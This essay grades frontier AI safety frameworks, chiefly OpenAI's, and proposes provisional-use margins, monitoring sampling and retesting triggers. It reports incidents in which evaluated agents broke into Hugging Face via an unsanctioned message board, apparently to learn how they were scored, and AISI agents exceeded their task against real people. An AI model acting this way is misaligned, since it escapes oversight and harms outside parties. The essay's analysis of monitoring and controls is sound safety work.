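| 4. Run in parallel with real decisions | Sealed results beside at least three releases, and two teams that separately assess the same files | On time, with every difference explained; agreement in all of at least 14 cases where either team finds a crossed threshold | "The result seldom depends on who does the assessment" |
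| 5. Used with outside review | Binding decisions, and a reviewer who sees all the evidence | The reviewer finds that the evidence supports the conclusion every time | "An independent expert agrees that our conclusions follow from the evidence" |
| 6. Used repeatedly with outcomes recorded | Forecasts that staff write before each release and check afterwards | At least 16 of 20 outcomes fall within 90% forecast ranges | "Our smaller predictions have mostly come true for models like these" |

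The pass marks for the second and third grades are calculated in the same way as for a run of failed break-ins, and they rule out failure rates above about 10%. The fourth grade requires only fourteen agreements, which rule out rates above about 19%, because crossed thresholds are rare. In sixteen of fifty files, at least one of Larkspur's teams found a crossed threshold, so collecting the twenty-nine cases needed for the stricter standard would take about ninety files.

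The sixth grade is based on testing predictions about ordinary events, which doesn't require waiting for a disaster. Before releasing L4, Larkspur might forecast with 90% confidence that testers with better tools will get it to complete between 24 and 31 break-ins within six months. If such ranges do hold 90% of the time, five or more misses in twenty forecasts would happen only about 4% of the time. But passing with four or fewer misses is weak evidence. Ranges that held only 75% of the time would still pass about four times in ten, so Larkspur should keep counting after the twentieth forecast. Even then, a good record on ordinary events doesn't prove that the framework can prevent a catastrophe.

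A framework must pass every lower grade before it can receive a higher one, and it needs a separate grade for each risk. If Larkspur's framework were at grade 4 for attacks on water supplies and grade 1 for biological weapons, the framework as a whole would be at grade 1.

A developer can reach the first four grades without using the new framework to make any decisions. Larkspur should therefore reach grade 4 before production use and the last two grades afterwards.

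### Grading OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a useful test of the scale because OpenAI has used the framework for some of the industry's most important decisions. The table covers the public record for the current version, published in April 2025.

| Grade | What is public | Where the record is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All nine of METR's elements, and named bodies that advise, decide and oversee | How much risk OpenAI would tolerate |
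| 2 | Outside critiques, and OpenAI's admission that the wording of one safeguard rule was ambiguous | Whether anyone tried the wording on sample cases before publication |
| 3 | No results | Whether staff rehearsed, and how many planted errors they would catch |
| 4 | No results | Whether two teams have ever assessed the same model separately |
| 5 | Binding decisions, and outside tests of models and safeguards | Whether an outsider has reviewed a complete assessment, including the full Safeguards Report |
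| 6 | A record of incidents since September 2026 | Whether staff make forecasts before a release and check them later |

On this evidence, the framework is at grade 1. It fails grade 2 because OpenAI has not yet published the version in which it promised to clarify the ambiguous rule. The grade is based on what outsiders can establish and could understate what the company knows, since OpenAI may have run trials it hasn't disclosed.

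The grade also doesn't mean that the framework has no effect. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical even though this somewhat disadvantaged the company. That shows OpenAI will act on a result, but it doesn't show that another team would have reached the same result.

Anthropic has published more evidence for the middle grades, including a rehearsal of a sabotage report and several outside reviews. But each covered only one threat, and in one review METR found that the evidence didn't support the conclusion.

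### Is an immature framework better than none?

At three releases a year, Larkspur would need about a year to reach grade 4, and it would keep selling models during that time. Critics and defenders of today's frameworks disagree about what a developer should do in the meantime.

Critics fear that an untested framework creates false assurance. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus and its emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management. A company can therefore appear careful by following these practices and still be unsafe.

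Suppose one model in ten would enable a serious attack if Larkspur sold it to everyone. The managers believe that their framework catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 90% of harmless ones. If they are right, the chance that a model is dangerous after passing is

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%.

But nobody has tested the framework, and it actually catches only 30% of dangerous models. A model that passes then has about an 8% chance of being dangerous, only slightly below the 10% Larkspur started with.

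In this example, the untested framework does harm only if it replaces a precaution that worked. Before Larkspur had a framework, it sold models only to vetted customers, which cut each model's risk from 10% to 1%. If it drops the vetting for models that pass, each one's risk rises to 8%. If it keeps the vetting, the risk falls slightly, to 0.8%.

Companies do make that mistake. OpenAI left the model that broke into Hugging Face unmonitored because it had rated the model's ability too low.

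Defenders reply that companies are releasing models anyway, and that without a framework, release decisions would rest on executives' judgement, which nobody has tested either. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see California's law partly as a way to produce evidence that later policies will need, and a framework in use could produce such evidence too. Developers also say that frameworks improve with use. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) called its framework a "living document" and cited "continuous refinement".

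The point about releases is sound for a regulator that can't stop them, but weaker for a developer. Larkspur can't treat the sale of L4 as inevitable when its own chief executive is about to approve it.

A framework can largely mature before it is used. Larkspur can find ambiguous rules, missed errors and disagreements between teams before any release depends on the result. Real use adds things like commercial pressure and unexpected customer behavior, but a company learns from it only if it looks for its own mistakes. OpenAI had been using a framework for more than two years when the break-in exposed the gap in its monitoring.

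Outsiders also need a way to tell whether a framework is improving. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release among the gaps in regulation. While those gaps remain, a company can call its framework a living document for years without showing that it works any better.

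A developer should use an immature framework if it only adds precautions, as the defenders argue, but the critics are right that the developer shouldn't cite a pass as evidence that a model is safe. Some laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework regardless of how well anyone has tested it, so the practical question is how to limit the damage if the framework is wrong.

### Provisional use with wider margins

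Until its framework reaches grade 4, Larkspur could use the results to tighten safeguards but never to loosen them. It would not release L4 if the model scored badly, and if L4 scored well, Larkspur would still release it only to vetted customers, with the filters on.

The safety margin should be wide enough to cover known sources of error. Larkspur's capability threshold is twenty break-ins, but its stricter rules start at twelve to allow for chance and better tools. The rerun on L2 suggested starting them at ten. If two teams scoring the same test logs can differ by two break-ins, the rules should start two lower, at eight, until the teams agree more closely.

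Each part of this margin has a stated reason, so Larkspur knows what would justify narrowing it. If a clearer rule about crashed tools removes the difference between the teams, the starting point can go back to ten. A manager who had halved the threshold just to be safe wouldn't know when to narrow the margin, and would probably give in the first time it delayed a profitable model.

Provisional approval should also be easy to reverse. Larkspur could let each approval lapse after sixty days and withhold all model weights, since it couldn't recall them once published. The parliamentary committee lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps.

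The drawback is that some harmless models will face strict safeguards. Anthropic judged this reasonable for its biological safeguards in May 2025, but a small company might find it harder to bear. The provisional period therefore needs an end date, by which Larkspur either has the evidence for grade 4 or stops using the framework to approve releases. Temporary labels can last a long time. For example, OpenAI published its first framework as a beta in December 2023 and replaced it sixteen months later.

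### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's rewrite

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well some unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

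OpenAI already had a monitoring system that might have caught them. In August, OpenAI said it had focused this system on internal deployments of frontier models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The system didn't cover all other runs in which models used tools.

OpenAI's low estimate of the model's ability was especially damaging because it also removed the means of correcting it. A company that doesn't monitor the models it rates as weak won't see the behaviour that would prove the rating wrong. Larkspur could avoid this by monitoring a random 5% of the runs it considers low-risk. If agents misbehaved in 100 of those runs, Larkspur would have an over 99% chance of monitoring at least one. If they misbehaved in only one, the chance would be 5%, so sampling would catch a widespread problem but probably miss an isolated one. OpenAI's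 monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. At that rate, a 5% sample would add only about 1% to the computing power used by the low-risk runs.

OpenAI chose fuller coverage and now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, the model before Astra. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the work. The work could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection, which is a long time if hundreds of agents are already attacking another company.

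OpenAI's 2023 framework included a programme to look for "unknown unknowns". It already listed cyberattacks as a danger, but OpenAI did not expect one to start inside its own evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023, to unify its safeguards across training and deployment. Axios reports that models were by then approaching or reaching critical thresholds that had been only hypothetical in the document.

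The rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* has taken longer than the events that prompted it, and OpenAI had not published a new version by 5 December 2026. OpenAI used the existing version to rate Astra in September, and has since set out newer practices in its guidelines for training and its November guide. It was therefore applying thresholds from April 2025 alongside requirements from several later posts, and an outsider would struggle to tell which rule takes priority where they differ.

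Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested frontier models for three years, wrote on 12 October that recent progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems" across the industry. It wants to help developers agree on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it isn't asking for compulsory requirements. A month later, the parliamentary committee agreed that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks, but it wants more than voluntary cooperation. The gaps it lists include the lack of legal powers to access models and to stop dangerous work.

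### When to test a framework again

If practices can fall behind this quickly, a grade needs to lapse when the conditions it was based on change. Lavin and colleagues have such a rule for machine learning. Any change to a component of a deployed system sends it back to level 7 or earlier. At level 7, engineers test how the parts work together. Larkspur could adopt its own version of this rule.

| What changes | Example | What to repeat |
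|---|---|---|
| A model goes beyond the tested range | L4 completes 38 break-ins, but the trials covered models that complete up to 30 | Threat models, thresholds and a parallel run |
| People can use a model in a new way | Engineers let L3 launch other agents | Paper review and a rehearsal |
| Someone rewrites a rule | A break-in now counts even if a tool crashed halfway | Paper review with new sample cases |
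| The assessors change | Three of the five testers leave | Planted errors, and old files that the previous team assessed |
| A safeguard fails | Filters were off on one route | Every assessment that relied on the filters |
| A test stops being informative | Every new model completes 39 or 40 break-ins | A parallel run with a harder test |
| There is a serious incident, at Larkspur or elsewhere | Another company's agents escape from an evaluation | A rehearsal of the same incident at Larkspur |

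Staff changes are easy to overlook because the written rules stay the same. In *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), Constantin describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If a company did replace such a team, its earlier trials of the framework would show only that the previous assessors could use it.

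Regular reviews can catch gradual changes that don't set off any of these triggers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI formally assesses that framework at least once a year. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models, and it must revise a report if further training or a new integration increases the risk. A yearly review alone is probably too slow while models improve this quickly.

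*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that more frequent checks keep assurance up to date but slow down development and safety teams. If Larkspur's staff had to do a new parallel run after every spelling correction, they would stop correcting the document. The amount of retesting should depend on which judgements a change could alter.

A developer also needs to know when it may resume work after a pause. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, reports a literature search that found no numbers, or even a firm set of conditions, for resuming. The usual condition is that risk has fallen to "an acceptable level", which is circular unless someone defines acceptable. The closest proposal from that search, by Alaga and Schuett, sets a higher bar for resuming than for pausing but doesn't define adequate safeguards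 for each capability.

The AI Security Institute had to make this decision about its own work. In August, it reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and said it would first tighten limits on internet access, add live monitoring and review how it designs the tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made those changes by 1 October and could resume most evaluations. Conditions like these are much easier to check than "an acceptable level". But they specify what staff must do, and a developer should also specify what a test of the new safeguards must show.

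Larkspur could pause sales of L3 whenever its safeguards stop fewer than 99% of attempts, and resume only after showing that they stop at least 99.5%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 598 test attacks with no successes. Safeguards that still failed 1% of the time would pass this test about once in 400 tries.
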